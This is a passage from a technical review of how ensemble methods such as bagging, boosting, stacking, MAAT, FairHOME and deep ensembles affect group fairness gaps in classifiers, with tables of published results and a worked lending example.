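| During training | 0.173 | 0.292 | 0.178 | 0.305 | 0.146 |
| After training | 0.094 | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.219 | 0.053 |

In 10 of the 12 cases, mitigation lowered the ensemble's score more than a single model's. A developer who already uses a random forest should therefore not expect bagging to reduce this loss. The best mitigated configuration, stacking with mitigation after training, scored 0.768, compared with 0.746 for the single unmitigated model and 0.821 for unmitigated stacking. A study that reported only the first two scores would seem to show that mitigation did not lower the score.

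### How much fairness the ensembles gave up

The F1 gains also came with larger fairness gaps. The table gives the disparate impact ratio on the same kind of scale, where the configuration closest to parity on each dataset scores 1. A single model with no mitigation scored 0.441.

| Mitigation | Single model | Bagging | Boosting | Voting | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.741 (0.350) | 0.566 (0.177) | 0.723 (0.394) | 0.553 (0.315) | 0.616 (0.269) |
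| During training | 0.865 (0.379) | 0.742 (0.329) | 0.803 (0.296) | 0.408 (0.353) | 0.460 (0.357) |
| After training | 0.529 (0.213) | 0.494 (0.066) | 0.507 (0.076) | 0.200 (0.114) | 0.379 (0.228) |

All 12 mitigated ensembles were further from parity than the corresponding single model. Boosting's score fell by 0.02 to 0.06, which fits Feffer and colleagues' description of the penalty as slight, but voting lost more than half its score with mitigation during training.

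Part of this penalty comes from the design of the experiment. The single mitigated models had already been selected using a filter for disparate impact, whereas a vote among four fair classifiers includes the three that were passed over for the one used alone.

Stacking with mitigation after training had the highest mitigated F1 but scored 0.379 on disparate impact, lower than the single model with no mitigation. On that measure, it recovered F1 by undoing the correction. Calibrated equalized odds targets error rates, so it may have narrowed a gap that this table doesn't measure. Boosting with mitigation during training kept most of the fairness gain (0.803 against 0.865) while raising F1, which makes it the most promising combination in the study.

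Ten of the 12 ensembles had a steadier disparate impact ratio than the single mitigated model. Whether that helps a model meet a required minimum depends on whether its average ratio is above that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.8, and a single model's ratio averages 0.85 over repeated training with a standard deviation of 0.10, while an ensemble's averages 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If both are normally distributed, the single model falls below 0.8 about 31% of the time and the ensemble about 16%. If both averaged 0.77 with the same standard deviations, the single model would fall below 0.8 about 62% of the time and the ensemble about 84%.

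### Where in the ensemble the mitigation goes

A developer can mitigate bias once for the whole ensemble or separately in each member. Feffer and colleagues compared the two approaches for methods that act before training. The average disparate impact ratio was about the same, but mitigating each member usually gave less volatile results. With voting, the average ratio was 0.462 for both approaches, while volatility was 0.308 for mitigating each member and 0.615 for mitigating the whole ensemble. With bagging of 50 trees, the volatility of the selection gap was 0.120 for mitigating each member and 0.558 for mitigating the whole ensemble.

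The variance formula in the previous section would predict this. If a mitigation method runs once, any error in its fit affects every member, whereas separate fits make partly different errors, which average out. Running the method once per member is steadier but takes more time and memory.

In stacking, the final model's inputs matter more. Scikit-learn, the machine learning library that supplied the ensembles, can give the final model either the members' predictions alone or those predictions plus the original features. When the members were mitigated and the final model received only their predictions, the disparate impact score was 0.832. It fell to 0.106 when the final model also received the original features and was not itself mitigated. The final model learns from the same records as before, so with the original features it can relearn the pattern that mitigation had removed from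 its members. Mitigating only the final model gave a score of 0.670.

### Which datasets suit which combination

Feffer and colleagues turned the results into a guide for choosing a starting configuration. They divided the datasets into four classes by size (above or below 8,000 rows) and baseline unfairness (a disparate impact ratio above or below 0.49). Within each class, they kept configurations in the top third for both F1 and disparate impact and averaged their results. The table shows the first choices in the October version.

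| Datasets | Best for disparate impact | Best for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, less unfair (German Credit, fire department exam, two versions of COMPAS) | Single model, mitigated during training | Bagging of 10 models mitigated during training |
| Small, very unfair (teaching evaluations, Titanic) | Single model, mitigated after training | Boosting of 500 models mitigated before training |
| Large, less unfair (speed dating, Bank, MEPS panel 19) | Single model, mitigated during training | Stacking, mitigated before training |
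| Large, very unfair (MEPS panels 20 and 21, nursery admissions, Adult) | Boosting of 50 models mitigated during training | Boosting of 10 models mitigated during training |

The guide always recommends an ensemble for F1, but recommends one for disparate impact only on large and very unfair datasets. A separate automated search could choose any configuration and optimized a blend of the two measures. It picked an ensemble for six of the 13 datasets.

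Some of the recommended configurations performed very badly. On both versions of COMPAS, the configuration recommended for F1 had an F1 of 0.0. On Adult, the configuration recommended for F1 had an F1 of 0.09 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.81. The automated search on Adult chose a single model with an F1 of 0.66 but a ratio of only 0.29. Adult's labels have a ratio of 0.28, so that model removed almost none of the disparity.

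One cause is that the top-third filter removes most results from the harder datasets. Feffer and colleagues tested the guide by rebuilding it 13 times, leaving out one dataset each time. Leaving out German Credit changed all three recommendations for each of the three measures they checked, while leaving out either version of COMPAS changed nothing. They see the overall result as a sign that the guide is fairly robust, but a dataset can also have no influence because few of its results passed the filter. The advice for small, less unfair datasets appears to come mostly from German Credit.

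The cutoffs also separate MEPS panels 19 and 20, which come from the same health survey and have nearly identical baseline ratios (0.490 and 0.488). The recommended configuration for F1 scored 0.25 on panel 19 and 0.43 on panel 20.

How well the protected attribute predicts the outcome may matter more than either cutoff. Feffer and colleagues ranked each dataset's features by their importance to an XGBoost model. In German Credit, Bank and the speed dating data, the highest-ranked protected attribute was between 17th and 24th, the baseline ratio was 0.75 or higher, and fair and accurate models were easy to find. In the teaching evaluations and on Titanic, the protected attribute ranked first or second, and the recommended fairness configurations reached ratios of only 0.54 and 0.36. But a low rank doesn't guarantee that fair and accurate models are easy to find. Sex ranked only 19th on Adult,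 but the top feature was being married, which is closely tied to sex.

Every dataset also counts equally in the averages, whatever its size or quality. The fire department data cover only 118 people, so each test set holds about 39, and one decision can move a group's selection rate by several percentage points. The Titanic data include the lifeboat a passenger left in, and a feature for lifeboat 13 had 79% of the total feature importance. Because the lifeboat data nearly record who survived, results on this dataset are weak evidence about prediction. The speed dating configuration with an F1 of 1.0 may have a similar flaw.

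### Ensembles built for fairness

Feffer and colleagues deliberately used standard parts. Other researchers have built the fairness correction into the way an ensemble combines its members. Kenfack, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Ensemble On the Fairness of Classifiers in Machine Learning*, gave each member a weight based on its accuracy and its fairness:

weight = α × (member's accuracy / sum of all accuracies) + (1 − α) × (member's fairness / sum of all fairness scores).

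Suppose three members have accuracies of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.72 and disparate impact ratios of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With α at 0.5, their weights are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38, so the fairest member counts most. With α at 1, the weights are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, which are nearly equal because the accuracies are close. In a majority vote, these weights don't change any decision, because no member has more than half the total weight at any value of α, so any two members still outvote the third. The weights can matter when the ensemble averages scores or has more members.

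Kenfack and colleagues reported that the weighting reduced the trade-off between fairness and accuracy within ensembles. According to Feffer and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind used at most three datasets, except for Agarwal and colleagues' study of the reductions method, which used more.

An older ensemble design, also described by Feffer and colleagues, uses its models' prediction when they all agree. When they disagree, it gives the favorable label to anyone in the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable label to everyone else. If the lender's models disagreed about everyone who scores 0.4 or 0.6, this rule would select 40 people from A and 50 from B with an accuracy of 0.74, the same as the reject option. The size of the correction depends on how much the models disagree, so the lender can't set a particular gap.

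#### MAAT

*MAAT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) averages the probabilities from two models. One is an ordinary model trained for performance. The other is trained on data from which MAAT has deleted some favorably labeled people in the advantaged group and some unfavorably labeled people in the disadvantaged group, so that both groups have the same base rate.

For the lender, this means deleting 24 repayers from A and 24 non-repayers from B, which leaves each group with 34 repayers and 42 non-repayers. If the fairness model has group as an input, it in effect raises A's threshold to 0.63 and lowers B's to 0.39. It then selects 40 people from A and 50 from B, which reverses the gap. Averaging it with the ordinary model halves the correction, so the thresholds become about 0.57 and 0.44. Nobody in the example scores between those values and 0.5, so MAAT would return the original decisions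 and leave a gap of 30 points. With 80% of the weight on the fairness model, MAAT would select 40 from A and 30 from B, for an accuracy of 0.76.

Overshooting of this kind may explain why the average did better than the fairness model alone in the experiments. Chen and colleagues tested MAAT on seven tasks with three types of model and 50 repeats, using three fairness measures and five performance metrics.

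| Result | Fairness model alone | MAAT | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved fairness | 81.0% | 96.8% | 87.3% |
| Lowered performance | 65.7% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| Beat Fairea's random overwriting | 79.0% | 92.2% | 80.0% |

MAAT lowered performance slightly more often than reweighing did, but it also improved fairness more often. The result is therefore better described as more fairness for a similar loss than as recovered accuracy. Averaging helped much more with MAAT's own fairness model than with others, raising the share of cases that beat Fairea from 79.0% to 92.2%. When Chen and colleagues used a reweighed model instead, the share rose only from 80.0% for reweighing alone to 84.0%.

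MAAT also needs an accurate performance model. With logistic regression, a support vector machine or a random forest, it beat Fairea in 96% to 97% of cases. With naive Bayes and a single decision tree, which were less accurate, it did so in 35.3% and 54.6% of cases, respectively. The best weighting of the two models also varied by task. Equal weights were best overall, but on Adult with sex as the protected attribute, giving the performance model 80% of the weight worked best.

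#### FairHOME

*Diversity Drives Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FairHOME, which uses only one model. It copies each person's record once for every other combination of protected attributes. For example, a white woman's record gets three copies, marked as a white man, a non-white woman and a non-white man. The model classifies the original and the copies, and FairHOME uses the majority label, or the favorable label if there is a tie.

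People who differ only in protected attributes therefore always get the same answer. This differs from deleting the attributes before training, which barely changed the gap in Kamiran and Calders' experiment on Adult. A model trained without sex can put more weight on marital status instead. A model trained with sex is less likely to do so, and FairHOME then cancels the direct effect of sex when it makes a decision. Any effect through marital status remains. In the running example, the lender's score treats both groups alike, so every copy would get the same decision and the gap would stay at 30 points.

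Chen and colleagues tested FairHOME on 24 combinations of dataset and model, repeating each 20 times. They measured fairness across subgroups defined by all protected attributes together. The largest difference in selection rate between any two subgroups fell from 19.5 to 11.6 points on average. Accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.791 and macro-F1 from 0.675 to 0.664. FairHOME beat Fairea's baseline in 87.7% of cases, compared with 81.0% for the best of seven other methods, including MAAT.

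F1 fell by 1.1 points on average, but it fell more where the gaps between subgroups were widest. On COMPAS, where the largest subgroup difference was 40 to 51 points before mitigation, macro-F1 fell by 3.3 to 4.0 points, depending on the model. On Adult it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. On credit card defaults, where the gap was small before mitigation, macro-F1 sometimes rose.

Averaging the copies' probabilities instead of counting their votes made almost no difference, beating Fairea in 86.8% of cases. Chen and colleagues also tried changing the features that correlate with the protected attributes, so that a copy marked as male would have typically male values elsewhere. This reduced the largest selection gap by 61% instead of 41%, but it narrowed the gaps in true positive rates less and beat Fairea in only 80.4% of cases.

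FairHOME is easy to adopt because a company can add it to a model already in use. But it can't provide the usual benefit of an ensemble, because all its votes come from one trained model and an unlucky training run affects every vote.

Neither evaluation shows whether a purpose-built ensemble beats the simplest alternative, which is to set group-specific thresholds on the most accurate model. In Cruz and Hardt's experiment, that approach matched or beat every other method. The closest equivalents were the reject option in MAAT's evaluation and equalized odds post-processing in FairHOME's. Equalized odds post-processing changes final labels without using the scores, so it can lose more accuracy than score thresholds do.

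#### Newer designs

Later methods are variations on the same ideas. According to *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025), MirrorFair combines predictions for a person's real record and a counterfactual one in an ensemble that adapts to the task. *Reducing Bias in Classification using Fairness Stacking Meta-Learning* (2026) proposes training four types of model on Adult, excluding any that miss a fairness threshold, and stacking the rest. As the three-member example in the previous section shows, models that are each fair can still produce an unfair combination. A developer would also need to check that the final model doesn't reintroduce the gap, as it did in Feffer and colleagues' stacking experiment when it received the original features as input.

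### Equally good models that disagree about people

Average F1 and its volatility describe a whole test set. Two models with the same accuracy and fairness gap can still make opposite predictions for many of the same people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Long and colleagues found that fairness interventions increased predictive multiplicity in random forests, and that the usual metrics did not show the increase. On Brazilian college entrance exam data, interventions cut the average odds difference between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. But for about half of the students, scores varied more between forests trained with different random seeds than they had before the intervention.

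A fairness constraint can increase disagreement among the best models, even though it leaves fewer acceptable ones. Long and colleagues show this with an example that uses one feature and a single threshold. Without a fairness requirement, one threshold is the most accurate, and its average odds difference is 0.15. A limit of 0.10 rules out that threshold. The best remaining choices are two thresholds, one on each side of it, with equal accuracy and equal fairness. People who fall between them get different predictions depending on which one the developer picks.

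The lender faces the same problem. Without a parity requirement, the single most accurate rule is to approve everyone who scores above 0.5. To select 45 people from each group, the lender must reject 15 of the 20 people in A who score 0.6 and approve 15 of the 20 in B who score 0.4. In each group, there are 15,504 ways to choose those 15 people, and all of them give the same expected accuracy and no gap between the groups, so the outcome for these 40 applicants depends on an arbitrary choice.

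The strictness of the fairness limit made little difference to the disagreement between models. When Long and colleagues trained models on US high school data, predictions varied about as much between models with a tight limit as between models with a loose one, and in both cases more than between models with no intervention. The choice of intervention mattered more, and one that they tested produced models whose predictions agreed for 90% of people.

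Their remedy is to train several fair models that differ only in their random seeds and average the scores. If two developers each built such an ensemble from m models, the probability that their scores for the same person differ by v or more is at most

4 × e^(−v²m/2).

With 30 models in each ensemble, the chance of a difference of 0.5 or more is at most 9%. For a difference of 0.2, the bound is not useful at 30 models, and it takes about 220 to bring it below 5%. In practice, 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the high school data were enough to make the scores as consistent as those of the original forests.

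Ensembles that give similar scores can still make different decisions. If a person's average score is almost exactly at the 0.5 threshold, two ensembles can classify them differently, so Long and colleagues' guarantee for decisions requires that few people have scores near it.

They also have no proof that the ensemble stays fair, although the average odds difference remained low in their experiments. It could fail in the same way as the weighted vote in the previous section. Averaging many rules that satisfy parity would give every borderline applicant a stable answer, but it would bring back the gap of 10 points in B's favor. The lender would still need group thresholds on the averaged scores, and training 30 fair models would take a lot of compute for anything much larger than a random forest.

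## What ensembles do to group gaps without any mitigation

An ordinary ensemble has no fairness target, but it can still change a group gap because combining models changes the decisions about some people, who may come mostly from one group. Some researchers have found that ensembles nearly eliminate group gaps, while others have found that ensembles often widen them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different fairness measures and the gaps in their data had different causes.

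### Bagging with the option to abstain

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how far a person's result depends on which records a model happened to train on. They trained 101 models by bagging and compared the 101 decisions about each person in the test set. Self-consistency is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, agree about the person. If n₁ of B models select someone and n₀ reject them,

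self-consistency = 1 − 2n₀n₁ / [B(B − 1)].

This equals 1 when the models are unanimous and 0.495 when 101 models split 51 to 50. The formula doesn't use the recorded label, so the value is also 1 when every model is wrong about a person.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the rest. For nearly a quarter of defendants, the models split almost evenly. Self-consistency was almost identical for white and non-white defendants. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but the models agreed less often about men than about women.

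A majority vote treats a 51 to 50 split the same as a unanimous decision. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain when a person's self-consistency is below a chosen minimum. They used 0.75, which requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree.

On Adult with random forests, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell from 6.3 to 4.1 points. Error fell from 17% for single models to 8% among the people who still received a decision. Among the people on whom the ensemble abstained, error was close to 40%, so many of the abstentions avoided a wrong answer. But somebody still has to decide those cases, and if a human reviewer also got 40% of them wrong, error over everyone would be about 16%, barely below the 17% for single models.

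A second version used 101 members, each a bagged ensemble of 51 models. These members agreed more often, so this version abstained much less, but error fell only to 14% and the gap only to 5.8 points.

Cooper and colleagues ran the method on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit, a Taiwanese credit card dataset, newer census data and two large sets of US mortgage applications. They concluded that most of these benchmarks are close to fair once variance is accounted for, even without a fairness method. Adult was one of two exceptions. They also concluded that fairness methods are often unnecessary in practice, and that experiments with only a few models can find gaps that are mostly due to chance. The last point is convincing because each group's error rate varied widely between individual models on the same task.

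### Does abstaining make the decisions fair?

The claim that most benchmarks are close to fair is weaker, because the results leave out everyone on whom the ensemble abstained. On Adult, that was 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women. The claim also rests on error rates, and selection rates can behave quite differently.

In the running example, suppose the lender's models disagree about everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.4, and the ensemble abstains on all of them. It then decides on 60 people in each group, selecting 40 from A and 10 from B. Accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.90 and is the same in both groups, but the selection gap widens from 30 to 50 points and the equal opportunity gap from 0.21 to 0.30. The gaps widen because the groups were most alike in the borderline cases, and removing those leaves mostly strong applicants in A and mostly weak ones in B.

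Much the same happened on COMPAS with random forests. The ensemble abstained on about 54% of both white and non-white defendants. Among the remaining defendants, the gap between the two groups in the share predicted to reoffend grew from 13.0 to 24.3 percentage points.

The published false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate, so they must be shares of the whole group. A standard false negative rate divides by the number of people with a positive label, which changes the result when base rates differ. The table gives the Adult figures for random forests, recalculated from the published numbers.

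| Adult, random forests | Single models: women | Single models: men | With abstention: women | With abstention: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without a decision | 0% | 0% | 11.2% | 28.4% |
| Error rate | 9.0% | 21.2% | 4.2% | 10.7% |
| False negatives, share of the whole group | 5.3% | 11.6% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| False negatives, share of high earners | 46.5% | 36.6% | 46.1% | 28.9% |
| Selection rate | 9.8% | 29.8% | 4.8% | 21.9% |

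By the standard measure, women had more false negatives than men, and abstaining widened the gap from about 10 to 17 points because the ensemble missed a smaller share of high-earning men but almost the same share of high-earning women. The published measure instead shows more false negatives among men and a gap that narrowed with abstention. Abstaining also reduced the selection gap from 20.0 to 17.1 points, but the disparate impact ratio fell from 0.33 to 0.22, further from parity.

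On COMPAS, the same recalculation changes the false negative gap for single random forests from 0.9 points to about 12, and abstaining raises it to about 27. Cooper and colleagues say that their small gaps on COMPAS conflict with much of the earlier literature. The choice of denominator probably explains part of this.

On German Credit, the decision-tree ensemble abstained on 65% of men and women, then labeled 99.6% of the remaining women and 97.7% of the remaining men as good credit risks. An ensemble that approves nearly everyone it decides on will have small gaps between groups on almost any measure.

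On mortgage applications from New York in 2017, abstaining reduced false negatives from 10.1% to 3.3% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% of others. Both groups were better off, at least among the people who got a decision, but the gap between them rose slightly, from 0.7 to 1.1 points, because the rate for others fell a little more.

### Deep ensembles on faces and chest X-rays

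A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several neural networks that share a design but were trained from different random starting points. To test how this affects fairness, Schweighofer and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of five network designs, four prediction targets and five repeats, or 1,000 in total. Three of the targets were a person's age, gender and race, each reduced to two categories and predicted from photographs in the FairFace dataset. The researchers tested these networks on both FairFace and UTKFace, a collection of photographs from other sources. The fourth target was whether a chest X-ray in the CheXpert dataset showed no abnormality.

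Every ten-member ensemble predicted better than its average member. The table gives some of the changes for ResNet-50, a widely used network design, in percentage points. For CheXpert, the performance column uses AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Test data | Predicted attribute | Groups compared | Selection gap of a single network | Change in performance | Change in selection gap | Change in equal opportunity gap |
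|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Age | Gender | 17.3 | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace | Age | Race | 10.7 | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| FairFace | Gender | Age | 14.2 | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| UTKFace | Age | Gender | 29.6 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| UTKFace | Race | Age | 11.8 | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| UTKFace | Gender | Age | 18.0 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| CheXpert | No abnormality | Age | 13.8 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

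The gaps grew mostly on tasks where single networks already had a substantial gap, and the largest increases were bigger than the largest decreases. Most of the change came from adding the second network. Ensembles of larger networks widened the gaps more, and combining networks of different sizes did not prevent the widening.

The gaps widened even though predictions did not get worse for either group. When the networks predicted age, adding members reduced women's false positives and left their true positive rate unchanged, so fewer women got the positive label. Men's true positive rate rose and their false positive rate fell, which left their selection rate the same. The selection gap therefore grew through the drop in women's false positives.

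Accuracy rose for both groups on all 15 tasks, and no group's true positive rate fell significantly. This is the opposite of the leveling down that Zietlow and colleagues found when they applied fairness methods to face images. Whether unequal gains count as harm depends on whether the benefit being allocated is scarce. If a program has a fixed number of places, a better true positive rate for men could mean fewer places for women.

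Different base rates explain part of the starting selection gap. If two groups have the same base rate, their selection gap is a weighted average of their gaps in true and false positive rates. In the first row of the table, those gaps were about 15 and 7 points for single networks, but the selection gap was 17, which is too large to be their average. The positive label must therefore be more common for one gender than the other in these photographs, and averaging networks can't change that.

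### Why one group gains more

Averaging can improve a prediction only if the members differ. Schweighofer and colleagues measured the differences with predictive diversity. For one person, it is

log(average probability that the members give the true label) − average of log(probability that each member gives it).

Suppose two networks give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The log of their average is −0.51 and the average of their logs is −0.65, so the diversity, which is the difference between them, is 0.14. If both networks had given 0.6, the diversity would be zero and the ensemble would be no better than either network. The average diversity differed substantially between groups in the tasks where ensembles changed the gaps, but little in the other tasks.

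To test whether diversity causes the effect, they built an artificial task from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Networks had to tell T-shirts from shirts, given a pair of pictures. One group's pairs repeated the same picture, while the other's had two different pictures of the same kind of garment. In the second group, networks could learn to rely on either picture or both, so the networks differed more. Averaging raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4% but widened the equal opportunity gap from 8.0 to 13.3 points, and all the significant gains went to the group with two different pictures.

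In another version, both groups had one real picture. The second picture was random noise for the disadvantaged group and a blend of noise and another real picture, in varying proportions, for the advantaged group.

| Share of real picture in the blend | Change in accuracy | Change in equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.5 points | −0.4 points |
| 20% | +1.7 points | +1.4 points |
| 40% | +2.5 points | +3.7 points |
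| 100% | +3.0 points | +5.5 points |

Diversity rose along with the gaps, which supports the explanation. But the blend also gives one group more information, and the equal opportunity gap of single networks grew from 1.5 to 7.9 points across the same range. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of diversity from that of a second useful picture.

### Correcting the averaged score

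Single neural networks tend to be overconfident and give scores near 0 or 1. In Schweighofer and colleagues' experiments, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave a single network about the same accuracy, and the best threshold varied from run to run. The ensemble's averaged scores were better calibrated, and each group had a clear best threshold that stayed nearly the same across runs. This makes group thresholds more useful for an ensemble than for a single network.

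For gender prediction on FairFace, Schweighofer and colleagues chose thresholds to reduce the selection gap between age groups to five points. The ensemble's gap fell from 14.2 to 5.5 points, and its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 91.1%, still above the 89.9% of a single network with no correction. For age prediction, the gap between race groups fell from 11.6 to 6.3 points, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 81.8%.

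The correction was weaker on UTKFace because the thresholds came from FairFace images. In the gender task, the selection gap fell only from 18.1 to 11.7 points, still more than twice the target. A lender that sets thresholds on last year's applicants could have the same problem if this year's applicants differ.

Schweighofer and colleagues also tried giving fairer members more weight, much as Kenfack and colleagues had done with simpler models. The results generally fell between those of a single network and an equally weighted ensemble, and varied widely between runs.

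In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) object that group thresholds may not suit medical images, because an image doesn't record the patient's group and the datasets are often too small to set thresholds reliably. Their method enforces fairness in each ensemble member, using different held-out records for each, and then takes a majority vote. In *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, Zhao and Ng (2026) present an ensemble method that works after training and also covers regression and survival analysis.

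### When the worst-served group gains most

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found that deep ensembles help most on the categories that single networks classify worst. They averaged 20 networks with the same design, settings and training data. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories, they compared the ten categories a single network classified best with the ten it classified worst. With a ResNet-18 network, accuracy on the worst ten rose from 49.7% to 59.1%, and on the best ten from 92.0% to 94.2%. Average accuracy leveled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst categories kept improving up to 50.

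Disagreement between networks explains this result too. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of pictures, two ResNet-18 networks gave different answers for 33% of pictures in the worst categories and 9% in the best. Much of the variation came from the order of the training examples. Ko and colleagues conclude that single networks don't fail systematically on the worst categories, so averaging can correct their errors.

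The size of the effect may be overstated. A single network's ten worst categories include some where it did badly by chance, and another network would probably do a little better on those even without averaging. The categories are also types of object, such as ships and maple trees, not demographic groups, so unequal accuracy across them is not unfair.

One of the experiments does involve a protected attribute. Networks were trained to recognize blond hair in CelebA, where blond men make up less than 1% of the photographs. Averaging 20 networks raised overall accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%. Accuracy for blond men rose from 9.4% to 21.8%, so the ensemble still misclassified nearly four in five of them.

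A majority vote could not have produced this gain from members that averaged 9.4% accuracy. The vote is right about a person only when more than half of the members are, so it can at most double the members' average accuracy for a group, which would be 18.9% here. Either averaging the probabilities let a few confident networks outweigh the rest, or the single network used for comparison was less accurate than the average member.

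Claucich, Hooker and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to groups defined by sex or gender in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (FAccT 2025). They first generated artificial data on healthy and diseased male and female patients, and trained 20 small networks for each setup. They made the task harder for women by flipping some of their labels in the training data. In one setup, men made up 20% of the records and 40% of the women's labels were wrong. Averaging the networks raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3% and reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 1.9 points to almost nothing.

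They then tested ensembles of up to 20 ResNet-50 networks on CelebA and CheXpert. On CelebA, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men, whose accuracy had been lower, and by 0.7 points for women. On CheXpert, women's accuracy rose by 4.4% in relative terms, enough to overtake men's. The CheXpert gap was smallest with three networks, and larger ensembles widened it again in women's favor.

Two design choices made these results more likely. Before training, Claucich and colleagues balanced the data so that each sex had equal numbers of positive and negative labels. This removed any gap due to base rates, which an ensemble would not have corrected. They also varied the ratio of men to women and reported results at the ratios that worked best, 80% men for CelebA and 40% men for CheXpert. They measured fairness only by differences in accuracy, so the effects on selection rates and true positive rates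 are unclear.

Claucich and colleagues also found that training on equal numbers from each group gave the smallest gap when the task was equally hard for both, but when it was harder for one group, the best mix contained more people from that group. On CelebA, moving from an even split to 80% men narrowed the gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45%. Collecting more records from the group that is harder to classify may therefore improve fairness more than adding networks. They caution that their measure of difficulty, how models performed on balanced data, may also reflect how varied each group's records are.

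### Boosted trees and voting ensembles

For tabular data, Gohar and colleagues studied 168 ensembles that people had published for four datasets on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, and ran each one ten times. The comparison shows how much the design of an ensemble matters, but it can't measure the effect of combining models because it has no single-model baseline.

On Adult, the selection gap between men and women stayed between 17 and 20 points for all seven types of ensemble. Base rates differ by about 20 points, so an accurate model will usually have a selection gap of about that size. The equal opportunity gap varied more, from 8 points for XGBoost to 15 for AdaBoost, though XGBoost was also more accurate (87% against 86%).

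On the Titanic dataset, XGBoost had a selection gap of 65 points and AdaBoost had one of 81 points, though their accuracy was nearly the same. Gohar and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the trees. By default, AdaBoost's trees make a single split, while XGBoost's can be six levels deep. Sex is the most informative feature, so shallow trees rely on it heavily. Deeper trees can use other features to distinguish among men and among women. One XGBoost model whose trees were limited to two levels was much less fair than the others.

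This kind of gap arises when the trees all make the same simplification, so adding more shallow trees of the same kind won't necessarily remove it. When Gohar and colleagues set the same tree depth for AdaBoost and XGBoost, AdaBoost was fairer on every dataset except German Credit, where the difference wasn't significant. Replacing the best splits with partly random ones made forests less fair on three of the four datasets. Two-layer stacking reduced nearly all the fairness gaps in the stacking models they tested.

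### When averaging narrows a gap

The conditions follow from asking how often a retrained model would approve each person. Let p be the share of all retrained models that would approve a given applicant. A single model approves that applicant with probability p. A majority vote of many independent models almost always approves them if p is above one half, and almost never if it is below. In a group of N people, replacing a single model with a vote therefore changes the expected approval rate by

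[sum of (1 − p) over people with p above ½ − sum of p over people with p below ½] / N.

The first sum is the approvals that people lost through bad luck in training, and the second is the approvals that others gained through good luck. Applying the same formula only to people who would repay gives the change in the true positive rate.

In the running example, suppose every model approves people who score 0.9 and rejects those who score 0.1. In a group with unstable predictions, 55% of models approve a person who scores 0.6 and 45% approve one who scores 0.4. In a group with stable predictions, the models always follow the original rule.

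| Group with unstable predictions | Accuracy, single model | Accuracy, ensemble | Equal opportunity gap, single model | Equal opportunity gap, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| A only | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The ensemble always has a gap of 0.21, which is what the scores and the 0.5 threshold produce without training noise. If B's predictions are unstable, the noise was adding to the gap, so the ensemble narrows it. This case resembles blond men in Ko and colleagues' experiment. If only A's predictions are unstable, the noise was hiding part of the gap, so the ensemble widens it. This resembles the age predictions on FairFace, where men's true positive rate rose and women's didn't.

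The selection gap stays at 30 points in every row. Each group has as many people just above the threshold as just below it, so lucky approvals and unlucky rejections cancel out. If B's borderline applicants were mostly below the threshold, averaging would remove more lucky approvals than unlucky rejections, and B's selection rate would fall.

A developer can estimate each group's potential gain from how often the members disagree. Rystrøm and colleagues adapt a theorem by Theisen and colleagues that bounds the gain using the rate at which two random members disagree, divided by the members' average error rate. The vote's relative reduction in error is at most this ratio and at least the ratio minus one. If the members are wrong on 20% of a group and disagree on 10%, the ratio is 0.5, so the vote's error is between 10% and 20%. If they disagree on 24%, the ratio is 1.2 and the vote's error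 is at most 16%.

The theorem requires the ensemble to be "competent" on the group, which roughly means that cases where a small majority of members is right outnumber those where a small majority is wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues apply this separately to the positive cases in each group. They show that if members make independent errors, the condition holds when recall (the true positive rate) is above 50% and fails when it is below. The table shows the effect on the gap with 11 such members.

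| Recall of each member, A and B | Recall of the vote, A and B | Gap, single member | Gap, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 100% and 92% | 20 points | 8 points |
| 70% and 55% | 92% and 63% | 15 points | 29 points |
| 60% and 40% | 75% and 25% | 20 points | 51 points |

In the first two rows the vote helps both groups, though the gap widens in the second. Rystrøm and colleagues consider this kind of widening less worrying because it comes from one group doing better than expected. In the last row, voting lowers recall for the group that was already worse off. Real models share many of their errors, so the changes would be smaller. Still, the danger is greatest for a rare condition that most ensemble members miss in one group. The fairness interventions that Long and colleagues studied made models disagree more, so averaging mitigated models could shift the gaps more than averaging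 ordinary ones would.

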